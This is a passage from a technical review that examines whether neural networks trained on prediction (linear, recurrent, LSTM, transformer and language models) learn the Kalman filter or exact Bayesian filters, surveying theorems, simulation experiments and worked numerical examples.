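Sattar and colleagues prove the most direct result. Their network has two layers of weights and no activation functions. The first layer, G₁, turns the last L observations into a hidden vector, and the second, G₂, turns that vector into predictions of the next H observations. If the system has known control inputs, such as commands to an aircraft's rudder, G₁ also uses the inputs from those L steps. Training minimises the squared error over a single record of T steps, with a limit on the size of the weights, and does not use A, C, Q or R.

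The proof assumes that Gaussian noise affects every state variable and every measurement, and that control inputs are random during training. It also assumes that the system does not grow exponentially and that the observations would reveal the whole state if they had no noise.

The argument starts from the finite window. The filter's estimate is almost exactly a weighted sum of the last L observations, and the best forecasts of the next H observations are fixed linear functions of that estimate. For the running example with L = 3 and H = 2, ignoring the small effect of the cut-off, the weights are:

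| Forecast | Weight on y(t) | Weight on y(t−1) | Weight on y(t−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y(t+1) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| y(t+2) | 0.32 | 0.128 | 0.0512 |

The second row is 0.8 times the first because forecasting one step further ahead multiplies the estimate by A. The table is therefore the product of the column (1, 0.8) and the row (0.4, 0.16, 0.064), and the row computes the filter's prediction. A network with one hidden unit must split the table in the same way and can choose only the scale. For example, it could use the column (2, 1.6) and the row (0.2, 0.08, 0.032), and its hidden unit would then hold half the filter's prediction. With n state variables and n hidden units, the network can choose any similarity transform. The filter's estimate appears in the hidden layer because the layer is a bottleneck, just large enough to hold the information needed for the forecasts.

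The next step is to show that gradient descent has no bad place to get stuck. In the simplest case, the network predicts y(t+1) in the running example as g₂g₁y(t), with one weight in each layer. Its mean squared error is

4.197 + 5.778 (g₁g₂ − 0.523)²

This function is not convex. The weights (1, 0.523) and (0.523, 1) are both optimal, but their average is not. Apart from the optimal weights, the only point with zero gradient is g₁ = g₂ = 0. It is a saddle because raising both weights lowers the error, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. Sattar and colleagues show that, with enough data, the full problem very probably has the same structure, in which every local minimum is a global minimum and every other point with zero gradient has a direction in which the error curves downwards.

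Earlier work proves that gradient descent with small random perturbations escapes such saddles and reaches a global minimum in problems without constraints. Sattar and colleagues limit the size of the weights and leave convergence under this constraint open. Their recovery theorem therefore covers the best weights for the training data, but doesn't prove that training reaches them.

For those best weights, the squared error in the table of weights falls in proportion to 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors. The squared distance between the filter's estimate and the hidden vector, after a suitable similarity transform, falls at the same rate. The distance therefore falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The bound is weaker if some combination of state variables barely affects the forecasts. It also involves a trade-off in H, because forecasting n steps ahead is enough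 for every state variable to affect the forecasts, but longer forecasts include more unpredictable noise.

The theorem also assumes that the hidden layer has exactly n units. In principle, the training procedure finds n by trying several sizes and keeping the one with the lowest training error. But a larger network can match a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero, and it can also use those weights to fit noise, so training error can keep falling beyond n units. Error on new data would be a better criterion.

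### How much the simulations show

Sattar and colleagues tested the theory on random systems with four state variables, three measurements and two control inputs, and on a simulated underwater vehicle with eight state variables and a simulated aircraft with ten. They trained each network on one record, which was 10,000 steps long for the main synthetic results, and then ran the system again for about 1,000 steps. On this second run, they fitted the linear map that best converts the hidden vector into the filter's estimate, and calculated R², the share of the estimate's variance that the converted vector reproduces.

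| System | Mean R², one-step forecasts | Mean R², five-step forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Underwater vehicle | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Aircraft | 0.979 | 0.980 |

The worst result was for the aircraft's tenth state variable, with an R² of 0.82 for one-step forecasts and 0.84 for five-step forecasts.

These scores are less impressive than they look. The map was fitted and scored on the same run, but this is a small problem because the synthetic map has only four coefficients per state variable and about 1,000 steps to fit. The choice of run matters more. Every control input followed the same sine wave, with a period of 50 steps and a growing amplitude. A stable system driven this way soon moves mostly at the frequency of the wave, so two numbers describe most of its motion, however many state variables it has. The network also receives the control inputs, so it could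 score well by reproducing the system's response to them, even if it weighed the noisy observations badly. Fitting the map on one run with random inputs and scoring it on another would be a harder test. Repeating this with an untrained first layer would show how much of the score comes from training.

The one-step results give a reason for doubt, because they suggest that a high score on this test is possible without the mechanism in the theorem. The synthetic system has three measurements, so the best one-step forecast depends on only three combinations of the four state variables. The recovery theorem does not apply, and the forecasting task does not require the network to keep a fourth combination. Yet the mean R² was 0.999, slightly higher than for five-step forecasts, where the theorem's condition on H holds.

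The underwater vehicle is also outside the theory, because its simulated instruments have no measurement error. Without measurement error, the filter's gain in the running example would be 1, and the filter would copy each observation. The vehicle is therefore a weak test of whether a network has learned to discount noisy readings.

Sattar and colleagues also report that the training error for the synthetic systems was lowest with four hidden units, the true number of state variables. One unit was too few, with an average error of 310, but the averages for two to ten units were all between 0.62 and 0.72. Four units gave 0.618 and seven gave 0.621, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.04 across ten training records. The average rose from 0.666 with two units to 0.720 with three, although adding units cannot raise the lowest possible training error on a given record.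 The differences among two to ten units must therefore come from imperfect optimisation or chance differences between records, and they are not evidence that training identified the true number of state variables.

More convincingly, the distance to the filter's estimate shrank as the training record grew, for several window lengths. The direction of this change agrees with the theorem, though Sattar and colleagues did not test the rate.

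Because the network uses a window instead of recurrence, it is also much larger than the filter. For five-step forecasts on the synthetic system, the network has 260 weights and needs 50 past numbers at every step, while the steady-state filter has 48 weights and carries four numbers forward.

### Recovering the recurrence by regression

One can extract the recurrence from the weights of a window model after training. In *Finite Sample Analysis of Stochastic System Identification*, Tsiamis and Pappas (2019) estimate a table like the one above by regressing future observations on past ones, then factor it. In the running example, the factors are the column (1, 0.8) and the row (0.4, 0.16, 0.064). The column's first entry is C = 1, and its second divided by its first is A = 0.8. The row's first entry is AK = 0.4, so the gain K is 0.5. A, C and K are enough to build the recurrent filter.

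Tsiamis and Pappas prove that if the number of state variables is known, A, C and AK can be estimated up to a similarity transform, with errors that shrink roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Their analysis assumes no control inputs, so only noise excites the system. More noise therefore helps estimation by exciting the system more, but it also makes the regression less accurate.

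The regression avoids the problem of local minima because its forecasts are linear in the weights on past observations, which makes the squared error convex. However, it has more weights to estimate. In *Online Learning of the Kalman Filter with Logarithmic Regret*, Tsiamis and Pappas use the same regression to make predictions as the data arrive. They lengthen the window each time the number of observations doubles, because a fixed window would leave a small excess error at every step. With the growing window, the total excess over the filter's squared error grows only as a power of log N.

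### Gradient descent on recurrent weights

Training a recurrence directly is harder because the same matrix acts at every step, so the error contains high powers of W. Hardt, Ma and Recht (2016), in *Gradient Descent Learns Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove that gradient descent can nevertheless succeed for a system of the form

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C h(t) + D u(t) + noise

where u is a known input. Their algorithm moves the weights back into a permitted region after each step. With N sequences of length T, its expected excess error is at most proportional to √((n⁵ + σ²n³)/(TN)), where n is the number of hidden variables and σ² is the noise variance.

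The guarantee requires a condition on the eigenvalues of A. The coefficients of A's characteristic polynomial define a second polynomial, q(z) = 1 + a₁z + … + aₙzⁿ. For every complex number z with |z| = 1, the real part of q(z) must be larger than the absolute value of its imaginary part. Within the permitted region, the direction of steepest descent then always points at least partly towards the best weights. With a single hidden variable, q(z) = 1 − Az, and the condition holds only if A is between −0.707 and 0.707.

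Extra hidden units can remove this obstacle. A system with A = 0.8 fails the condition, but adding a second unit with eigenvalue −0.8 gives q(z) = 1 − 0.64z², which satisfies it. The larger network can still represent the same system by giving the extra unit zero weight in the output. Hardt and colleagues show that, under a mild condition on the eigenvalues, a number of extra units proportional to n is enough. Extra units may therefore make training easier, but they make it harder to compare the trained network's hidden state with the filter's.

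However, this theorem is not about filtering, because noise affects only the output, and the inputs and starting state determine the hidden state exactly. The proof also does not apply to the steady-state filter, even though the filter has a similar form when past observations are its inputs, and its W of 0.4 in the running example satisfies the eigenvalue condition. The proof requires inputs that are uncorrelated over time and independent of the noise, but observations are correlated with one another, and each contains the prediction error from its own step.

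In *Interpretable Gradient Descent for Kalman Gain*, Belabbas and Olshevsky (2025) study a filter, but fix A and C at their true values and train only the gain. They show that the gradient of the prediction error is a product of two factors. The first measures how strongly an error in the estimate affects later predictions, and the second is the covariance between the innovation and the error that remains after the correction. In the running example, a gain of 0.4 leaves a covariance of 0.42, so the estimate typically should have moved further towards the observation. Gradient descent therefore raises the gain, and the covariance reaches zero at a gain of 0.5.

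Belabbas and Olshevsky prove that, with infinitesimal steps, the gain converges to the Kalman gain from any starting value that gives a stable filter. Besides the usual condition on the disturbance, the result requires the pair (A, CA) to be observable, which means that noiseless observations reveal the whole state and A is invertible.

None of these theorems covers the case most important to the comparison, where gradient descent trains all the weights of a recurrent network using only a system's observations. Sattar and colleagues list recurrent networks as future work.

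### The effect of the starting weights

The size of a network's initial weights affects both what it learns quickly and what its recurrence looks like after training. In *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021) analyse extremely wide linear recurrent networks with random initial weights. In the limit of infinite width, training has the same effect as training a separate weight for each time lag, with a learning speed that falls roughly geometrically with the lag. With the initial variances used in their experiments, the speed is 2 for the newest input, 0.78 for the input two steps earlier and 0.0002 for the input ten steps earlier, so the same gradient changes the weight on that last input about 10,000 times more slowly than the weight on the newest.

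This bias towards short memory would do little harm in the running example, where the filter gives almost no weight to observations ten steps old. It matters when the state drifts slowly. With A = 1, Q = 0.02 and R = 2, the settled gain is only 0.095, and an observation ten steps older than the newest still gets 37% of the newest one's weight. A wide network that stops training early would give these older observations too little weight.

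In simulations by Emami and colleagues, the test error of a recurrent network with 1,000 hidden units rose when it had to reproduce inputs after a longer delay. A model that trained one weight per lag, all at equal speed, was almost unaffected. But short memory can also help when data are scarce. Emami and colleagues predicted a monkey's reaching movements from the activity of 52 neurons. With 4.5 minutes of data, the recurrent network had an R² of 0.604 for movement in one direction, and the equal-speed model had 0.586. With all 51 minutes, the recurrent network had 0.646 and the equal-speed model had 0.657.

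The analysis applies to networks so wide that training barely changes any individual weight. The recurrent matrix therefore keeps almost the same eigenvalues it had at random initialisation. Such a network can learn to predict like the filter by combining many random memories of past inputs, without learning the filter's recurrence.

Small initial weights lead to a different outcome. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) train linear networks to sum a white-noise input over time. They show that learning then reduces to a single eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix moving away from the rest. For a target that responds with a damped oscillation, a pair of eigenvalues separates instead. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) report that the weights align along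 one direction before the eigenvalue moves.

The result is much closer to the filter's compact recurrence. Vastola and Rajan study a sum in which older inputs count exponentially less, which has the same form as the filter in the running example. Their input is white noise, however, whereas observations of a hidden state are correlated over time. A network with small initial weights would plausibly also learn the filter through one separating eigenvalue, but these papers do not prove it.

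Vastola and Rajan add noise to the network's own hidden state, which removes much of the freedom to choose coordinates. Two networks related by a similarity transform can now have different errors, because one may store its signal in a noisier direction. Training favours the quieter directions. It also favours large input weights and small output weights, which strengthen the signal relative to the internal noise. If a penalty keeps the weights small and the noise is strong enough, the best solution sets the weights to zero and ignores the input.

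### What prediction error can identify

Suppose a linear network without internal noise has unlimited data and reaches the lowest possible prediction error. What this reveals about the system and its filter is limited:

| Quantity | Does the best predictor determine it? |
|---|---|
| Weights on past observations | Yes |
| Innovation covariance S | Yes, from the remaining errors |
| W, U and V | Up to a similarity transform, if there are no surplus units |
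| Gain K | Up to the same transform, and only if A is invertible |
| Q and R | Not in general |
| Original coordinates of the state | No |

A counterexample from Belabbas and Olshevsky shows how large the gap between prediction and state estimation can be. The system has two state variables, and its instrument measures the first:

x₁(t+1) = x₂(t) + w₁(t)

x₂(t+1) = w₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + v(t)

All three noises have variance 1. Each observation is the sum of three noise terms that appear in no other observation, so the observations are independent and the best prediction is always zero. A network trained to predict them does not need to store anything. But the current observation still helps to estimate the current state. The Kalman filter estimates x₁ as two-thirds of the observation, which reduces the error variance from 2 to 0.67. Training the gain for x₁ on prediction error would not change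 it, because the system discards x₁ after one step, so correcting x₁ never affects a later prediction. Q and R also cannot be estimated separately, because the data determine only the sum of the three noise variances.

Without a control input, this system satisfies the general assumptions of Sattar and colleagues but violates one of the rank conditions in their recovery theorem. It is therefore a counterexample to their claim that the assumptions imply these conditions when L and H are at least n. The theorem is unaffected because it states the rank conditions separately.

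Even the quantities that perfect prediction determines can be hard to estimate in practice. Hardt and colleagues construct two systems, one with a single hidden variable and the other with n + 1, whose responses to any input differ by an amount that shrinks exponentially with n. Neither system could produce the same responses with fewer hidden variables. With a realistic amount of data, a network could predict almost perfectly and still have the wrong number of hidden variables and mostly the wrong eigenvalues.

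## Experiments with recurrent networks on known systems

Experiments can test recurrent networks in which every weight is trained, a case the theorems leave out. If researchers generate the data from a system they designed, they can calculate the best possible estimate at every step and measure how far a trained network falls short of it.

### Training on the true state

In *State estimator design using Jordan based long short-term memory networks*, Kaur and Morris (2025) simulated a chain of ten masses joined by springs. The state consists of ten positions and ten velocities, but the instruments measure only the positions. The system is linear and the noise is Gaussian, so the Kalman filter is the best estimator.

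The experiments compared the Kalman filter with two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks whose nonlinear gates control what the memory keeps and adds. The standard version feeds its hidden units back into itself, while the Jordan version feeds back its latest estimate of the state, which is closer to what the filter does. Each network had 50 hidden units and was trained on 80 sequences of 500 steps to output the true positions and velocities. In training, the average starting values were between −1 and 1. The table gives mean squared errors over ten test sequences.

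| Estimator | Start within the training range | Start between 1 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.0174 | 0.0179 |
| Jordan LSTM | 0.0162 | 0.0567 |
| Standard LSTM | 0.0153 | 0.0459 |

Within the training range, both networks seem to outperform the Kalman filter, which should be optimal. The difference probably comes from the start of each sequence, where Kaur and Morris found that the filter's error was largest before it quickly converged. The filter is optimal only with the right starting distribution, which the networks could learn from the training sequences. The standard LSTM's advantage of 0.0021 per step adds up to about 1 per state variable over 500 steps, and a few bad estimates at the start could account for that. Scoring only the later steps would have shown how close the networks came to the converged filter.

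Outside the training range, the filter's error hardly changed, while the networks' errors were 2.6 and 3.2 times as large as the filter's. The networks also took longer to converge. In a steady-state linear filter, an initial error shrinks at the same rate whatever its size, so the networks had not learned the filter's rule. At most, they reached the weakest level of agreement, which is similar accuracy, and they did so only on data within the training range.

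Training on the true state also gives the network information that a filter's user rarely has. It fixes the coordinates of the state, which observations alone cannot determine. Takigawa's earlier master's thesis, *A comparison of the Kalman filter and recurrent neural networks* (2023), which Morris supervised at the University of Waterloo, compared the two kinds of estimator on several systems.

Kaur and Morris also tested the networks on a pendulum and a nonlinear oscillator, where their errors were 22% to 34% lower than those of an extended Kalman filter. But the extended filter is an approximation, so these results don't show how close the networks came to the exact posterior.

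### Learning from spikes alone

Makin, Dichter and Sabes (2015), in *Learning to Estimate Dynamical State with Probabilistic Population Codes*, trained a network without showing it the true state. They simulated an arm swinging from the shoulder, whose angle and angular velocity follow a linear system with Gaussian noise. Fifteen simulated neurons encoded the angle, each firing at random but most often when the angle was near that neuron's preferred value.

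With these neurons, the spikes in one time step give Gaussian evidence about the angle, centred on the preferred angle averaged over the spikes. The precision of this evidence is proportional to the number of spikes, which varies from step to step. The exact estimator is therefore a Kalman filter whose measurement noise varies but is known at each step from the spike count. No linear network with fixed weights can match this filter.

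At each step the network receives the spike counts and a copy of its own previous hidden activity. The hidden units respond to this input and then reconstruct it. The learning rule adjusts each connection using only the activity of the two units it joins, and gradually builds a model of how probable different inputs are. The network is not given the angle or velocity during training.

Makin and colleagues then decoded the angle from the hidden units over 40 trajectories of 1,000 steps. They compared the errors with those of the exact filter, an estimate from the current spikes alone, and Kalman filters fitted by expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden states and refitting the parameters. The network was more accurate than the current-spike estimate and a fitted filter with one state variable, and it came close to the exact filter and a fitted filter with two.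 A one-variable filter cannot track velocity, so the network must have used information about velocity that no single observation contains. The comparison with the fitted filters gave the same result on 36 systems with different stiffness, damping or inertia.

The fitted filters had an advantage because Makin and colleagues gave them the number of state variables and the relation between spikes and angles, both of which the network had to learn. But expectation maximisation often got stuck at poor solutions. The published comparison uses the best of 20 runs for each method, but most runs of the two-variable filter did no better than the one-variable filter and worse than all 20 networks with 180 hidden units. The exact filter is a better benchmark because its accuracy doesn't depend on a fitting procedure.

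In a harder version, a motor command also moves the arm, and a second population of 15 neurons carries a noisy copy of the command. The best fitted filter now needs three state variables. The network again came close to it, although no trained model quite matched the exact filter. To check that the network used the command, Makin and colleagues fitted another filter with access to the true states but treated the command as zero. This filter did worse than the network.

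In a network trained on an arm without a restoring force, about 200 of the 225 hidden units responded mainly to the angle at some earlier moment, with fewer units for longer delays. The units did not store the angle and the velocity separately, but two angles from different moments determine an average velocity, so the units together hold the necessary information. This arrangement is more like the ten-unit network from the introduction, which stores past observations, than the exact filter, which needs only two numbers for its mean and three for its covariance.

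Makin and colleagues also gave the trained network noiseless spike counts at different overall firing levels, which partly tests its update rule. A filter with a fixed gain would have the same error at every level. The exact filter has a smaller error at high levels because it gives the input more weight, and the network showed the same pattern with somewhat larger errors. This is evidence that the network weights observations by their reliability, but it does not show that the network also accounts for the uncertainty of its previous estimate, which the Kalman gain requires. Overall, the network comes close to the filter's accuracy and the angle can be read from its hidden units, but the experiment supports only part of the claim that its update rule is the same as the filter's.

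Other models of brain circuits begin with the Kalman filter and arrange neurons to compute it. Millidge and colleagues describe two in their paper on neural Kalman filtering. Wilson and Finkel (2009) adapted a line attractor, a network with a continuous line of stable activity patterns, to follow a one-dimensional stimulus. It behaves like the filter when prediction errors are small, but does not encode uncertainty. Denève and colleagues (2007) used a recurrent network in which the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Predictive coding networks for temporal prediction* (Millidge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents a more recent model, temporal predictive coding. The model finds each estimate by reducing prediction errors step by step, and can learn A and C with a local rule. However, it treats its previous estimate as exact. In the running example, with the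 correct noise variances, its gain would be 1.36/3.36 = 0.405 instead of 0.5, and its error variance would be 1.047 instead of 1. These models show that neurons could run something close to the filter. They are weaker evidence than a filter that appears after training, because the designer put the filter's equations or its objective into the circuit. Like the universal approximation theorems, they don't show whether learning would find such a solution. Makin and colleagues chose their network's feedback connections, but its sensitivity to delayed angles came from training.

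### Linear memory with a nonlinear readout

*Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* (NeurIPS 2025) describes networks that predict almost optimally in hidden Markov models with discrete states, even though the exact posterior in these models is a nonlinear function of the observations. The networks' recurrence is purely linear, and a softmax function at the output turns scores into probabilities. They predicted almost optimally both with weights the researchers designed and with trained weights. The trained networks also contained a low-dimensional representation of the state probabilities, although they were never given the states. This is evidence for the second level of agreement as well as the first.

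The working-or-faulty system from an earlier section, with its 0.9 probability of staying in the same state and its 80% accurate sensor, shows why this is possible. Suppose a linear network keeps a single score s. At each step it multiplies s by 0.6, then adds 0.5 if the reading is "faulty" and subtracts 0.5 if it is "working". With two possible readings, the softmax gives the next reading a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) of being "faulty". Starting from even odds, the probabilities are:

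| Readings so far | Exact filter | Linear score with softmax |
|---|---|---|
| One "faulty" | 64% | 62% |
| Two "faulty" | 70% | 69% |
| Three "faulty" | 72% | 73% |
| Three "faulty", one "working" | 55% | 52% |
| A long run of "faulty" | 72% | 78% |

The exact prediction levels off sooner because the system can always switch back. The linear score overshoots, but even after a long run this raises the expected log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens next, by less than 2%. Hidden Markov data are therefore a weaker test than one would expect from the exact formula, because a network can predict almost optimally on some of these systems without computing the nonlinear posterior. An experimenter has to choose a system on which the linear and exact predictions differ clearly.

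Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, identify a case in which the match is exact. Write w for the logarithms of the state probabilities before normalisation, and T for the matrix of transition probabilities from each state (column) to each state (row). The exact update is

w(t) = log(T exp(w(t−1))) + log-likelihoods of y(t)

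and a softmax of w(t) gives the posterior. If every state always moves to one particular state, and no two states move to the same one, T only reorders the entries of w. The logarithm and the exponential then cancel, and the recurrence is linear. For example, suppose a traffic light changes colour in a fixed order at every step and an unreliable camera watches it. A linear network can move its three scores round by one place and add the log-likelihood of the camera's reading under each colour. With a softmax readout, this network computes the exact posterior.

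If the light occasionally breaks the order, with a probability proportional to a small number ε, this network would give too much weight to old readings. Zhao and colleagues therefore multiply the old scores by 1 − δ and the new evidence by δ. They prove that, with a suitable δ, the state with the highest score is wrong at a long-run rate of order ε log(1/ε), which is also the rate for the exact filter.

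This guarantee covers the choice of the most probable state, but not the probabilities. In the working-or-faulty system with δ = 0.1, a network that starts from even odds and receives one "faulty" reading gives a 53% probability that the system is faulty, while the exact posterior is 80%. Such a network could choose the right state almost as often as the exact filter and still give a poor estimate of how likely its choice is to be right.

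### Reading the hidden state and changing it

Nonlinear recurrent networks also develop hidden states that resemble posteriors. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) compares trained LSTMs and Transformers with exact Bayesian filters for the processes that generated their data. In both kinds of network, a linear map plus a constant recovers the filter's beliefs from the activations, which is the second level of agreement.

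For some of the processes, a generalised model based on the mathematics of quantum theory needs fewer dimensions than any ordinary hidden Markov model. The activations on these processes followed the smaller model. A researcher who looks only for the probabilities of the hidden states in the simulation might therefore miss a more compact representation that predicts equally well.

Even a network that learns only from rewards can come to encode beliefs. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), recurrent networks learned to choose the actions that earn the most reward without seeing the full state. During training, the mutual information between their hidden states and the exact posterior increased, so each contained more information about the other. This increase also occurred on histories produced by random actions, though the mutual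 information was lower with more noise. Mutual information does not require a linear map, so this is weaker evidence than a successful linear readout.

All these results are correlations, so a hidden state could contain the posterior without the network using it to predict. One can test this by changing the hidden state and observing the output. In the running example, the change's effect should fade at the settled filter's rate if the network follows the filter's rule, and stop completely if the network only stores a window of observations, as the ten-unit network does.

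Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, carried out similar interventions on large language models instead of recurrent filters. They prompted six models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The best linear maps from the activations to the exact posterior had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Control maps fitted to posteriors in shuffled order had extremely low scores.

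They then overwrote or shifted the part of the activity that encodes the posterior. Their main interventions left the predictions about as accurate as those of the unaltered model. Substituting an unrelated posterior made the predictions much worse, so the predictions depend on this part of the activity.

Accuracy alone could not have established this, because on four representative processes one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters. The interventions do not show whether the models compute each posterior by updating the previous one, because a language model that can look back over its whole prompt might compute each posterior afresh.

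### Removing the nonlinearity

Training networks with less and less nonlinearity is a more direct way to find out what it contributes. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) used networks in which only P of the hidden units are nonlinear, usually with the rectifier, max(0, x). Because they trained a separate network for each value of P, their results show how much nonlinearity a network needs to learn a task, not the effect of removing it from a trained network.

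| Task | No nonlinear units | With nonlinear units |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a film review is positive | About as accurate as with 100 | No significant gain |
| Repeat eight symbols after 200 steps | Above chance, but inaccurate | Often perfect with one |
| Add two marked numbers from a long list | Impossible | Error lower by orders of magnitude with one |
| Respond to a stimulus according to an earlier cue | Chance | Almost perfect with one |
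| Learn eleven cognitive tasks at once | Solves two | One improves nearly all of them |
| Translate commands into sequences of actions | 20–30% correct | Over 99.9% with 32 in each of two networks |

None of these tasks has a hidden linear-Gaussian system and a known best filter, so the results cannot establish any of the three levels of agreement. They do show that much of what a recurrent network computes can be linear.

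In the film-review task, a single direction accounted for 98% of the variance in the network's activity. The network kept a running total along this direction, with an eigenvalue close to one. A Kalman filter for a slowly drifting quantity also keeps something like a running total, but so do many other methods of adding up evidence. The network also received word representations that already separated "good" from "bad", so much of the hard part of the task was done before the recurrence began.

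The best amount of nonlinearity depended on the task and the amount of training data. Fully nonlinear networks were the worst at repeating symbols and translated about 96% of the commands correctly. On the eleven cognitive tasks, networks with one to eight nonlinear units did better than both linear and fully nonlinear ones when trained on 20 examples per task, but fully nonlinear networks were best with 500.

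One nonlinear unit makes such a difference because it lets a network switch between linear rules. Each rectifier is either on or off, and the network is linear until one of them switches. P rectifiers allow up to 2ᴾ on/off combinations, each with its own recurrence matrix.

A single linear network adds the effect of a cue to the effect of a stimulus, so the cue cannot change what the stimulus does. If the task is to move towards a target after one cue and away from it after another, a linear network can learn either response but not both. A rectifier that the cue turns on lets the network use one rule after the first cue and the opposite rule after the second.

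Filtering with missing observations needs the same ability. In the running example, the settled filter computes 0.4 h + 0.4 y when a reading arrives and 0.8 h when it doesn't. Let m be 1 when the reading is missing and 0 otherwise, and set y to zero when it is missing. One rectifier is then enough:

h(t+1) = 0.4 h(t) + 0.4 y(t) + 0.4 max(0, h(t) + 20 m(t) − 10) − 4 m(t)

When the reading is present, the rectifier is off as long as h stays below 10, which is more than seven standard deviations above its mean. When the reading is missing, the rectifier outputs h + 10. The constants cancel, and the result is 0.8 h.

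This network handles the gap itself exactly, but at the next reading it still uses the steady-state gain, which is too low after a gap. Extra rectifiers could supply a few higher gains, but the network would also have to store how long the gap had lasted.

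## Experiments where the system itself is unknown

A network trained on one linear system can store that system's gain in its weights. If every sequence comes from a different system, no single gain is right for all of them, and the network has to infer how each system behaves while estimating its state. Researchers call this in-context learning because the network adapts to its input while its weights stay fixed. They train the network on sequences from thousands of random systems and test it on new systems.

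Suppose each sequence is equally likely to come from the running example, where A = 0.8, or from an otherwise identical system with A = −0.8. After a first observation of 3, the Kalman filters for the two systems predict 1.57 and −1.57. The systems are still equally likely, so the best prediction is the average, 0. A second observation of 1 has the same sign as the first, which raises the probability that A = 0.8 to 0.68. The best prediction of the third observation is then 0.75.

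The evidence about A comes from the product of neighbouring observations, which a linear network cannot compute. The best linear network with fixed weights gives the newest observation zero weight, because that observation's effect on the next one is positive in one system and negative in the other. This network's long-run mean squared error is 4.70, compared with 4 for a filter given A.

### What a perfect learner could achieve

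Most of these experiments compare networks with a Kalman filter that has the true A, C, Q and R. In a linear-Gaussian system no predictor has a lower average error, but a network without those parameters usually can't match it. The network's mean squared error is the sum of the filter's error, the extra error from not knowing the system, and the mean squared gap between the network's prediction and the best one possible without that knowledge. A better network can reduce only the last term. After one observation in the two-system example, the filter's error is 4.197 and not knowing A adds 1.58, so even the best possible predictor without A has an error of 5.78.

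The best possible prediction is an average of the predictions from every candidate system's filter, weighted by each system's probability, as in Magill's mixture. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) approximates this average by random sampling and uses it as a benchmark.

A cheaper baseline fits a single predictor to the observations so far. Fitting d weights to N observations raises the mean squared error by a fraction of roughly d/N. For the running example after 40 observations, this gives:

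| Predictor | Approximate mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Kalman filter with the true parameters | 4.00 |
| Filter with W and U fitted to the data | 4.20 |
| Least squares on the last two observations | 4.23 |
| Least squares on the last observation | 4.30 |
| Always zero | 5.78 |

A network with an error of 4.2 would therefore be 5% worse than the true filter but about as good as a filter fitted to the same data.

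The dual Kalman filter is another baseline. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (Akram and Vikalo, 2024) describes it as two alternating filters. One estimates the state using the current estimate of A, and the other treats the entries of A as a constant hidden state and estimates them using the current state estimate. The second filter ignores the error in that state estimate. In the running example, it would assume a noise variance of 1.36 + 2 = 3.36 when the prediction errors actually have variance 4, so it would somewhat understate the uncertainty in A.

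### Transformers that contain the filter by construction

Much of the work on unknown systems uses transformers, which keep the whole input available and compute weighted averages over it using a mechanism called attention. They have no hidden state that they update from step to step.

*Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (Goel and Bartlett, 2023) constructs a transformer for one given system, with A, C and the gain built into its weights. Its input includes the observations and its own past state estimates. From each past pair of estimate and observation, it computes the estimate that the filter's update would produce next. Attention then averages these computed estimates, giving less weight to those further from the newest one. If attention is selective enough, the result stays within any chosen distance of the Kalman filter's estimate at all times.

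For the running example, with a window of ten steps and a maximum error of 0.1, Goel and Bartlett's bound makes attention so selective that a candidate 0.1 away from the newest gets a relative weight of about e⁻⁵¹. With a window of one step, the construction is exactly the Kalman filter. The recurrence comes from feeding the estimates back in, and attention only has to avoid disturbing it. The construction is therefore close to a linear recurrent network, while a standard transformer that receives only observations lacks this feedback. Goel and Bartlett leave open whether training would produce such a solution.

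Akram and Vikalo put the system's parameters in the prompt, so one set of weights can serve many systems. They break the filter into multiplications, divisions, transpositions and weighted sums, which transformer layers can approximate. Processing one measurement at a time avoids inverting a matrix, because S(t) is then a single number. They also break the dual Kalman filter into these operations.

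Their algorithm performs 17 operations per observation, one after another, which makes 680 for a sequence of 40. The network they trained for linear systems has 32 layers. Each estimate depends on the previous one, so even if one layer could do all the operations for an observation, the algorithm would need 40 layers. The trained network must use some other method, at least on the longest sequences. A recurrent network doesn't need more layers for longer sequences because it applies the same layer at every step.

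### Transformers trained on random systems

In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?* (2023), Balim, Du and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 20,000 random systems with ten state variables and five outputs. After about 20 steps, its error on 1,000 new systems matched that of a Kalman filter given the true parameters.

The systems were very similar, which makes this result less surprising. Balim and colleagues drew every entry of A between 0 and 1, then rescaled A to make its largest eigenvalue 0.95. Before rescaling, such a ten-by-ten matrix typically has one eigenvalue near 5 and nine others of about 1 or less. After rescaling, nearly every system has one slow mode that shrinks by the same factor, 0.95, at each step, and nine modes that almost vanish within a step or two. The entries of C also lie between 0 and 1, so all five outputs respond about equally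 to the slow mode. A single fixed filter for the average system might also have done well, and would have been a useful baseline.

The transformer did worse when A was upper triangular, with eigenvalues spread between −0.95 and 0.95. Balim and colleagues attribute this to longer-lasting correlations between outputs. The systems also differed more from one another, which made the task a better test of adaptation.

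In another test, the transformer was trained with both noise variances at 0.1, and then the noise was changed. Its performance deteriorated, especially when the noise increased. Scaling Q and R by the same factor leaves the gain unchanged, so a network that had identified the system and was running its filter should cope with such scaling.

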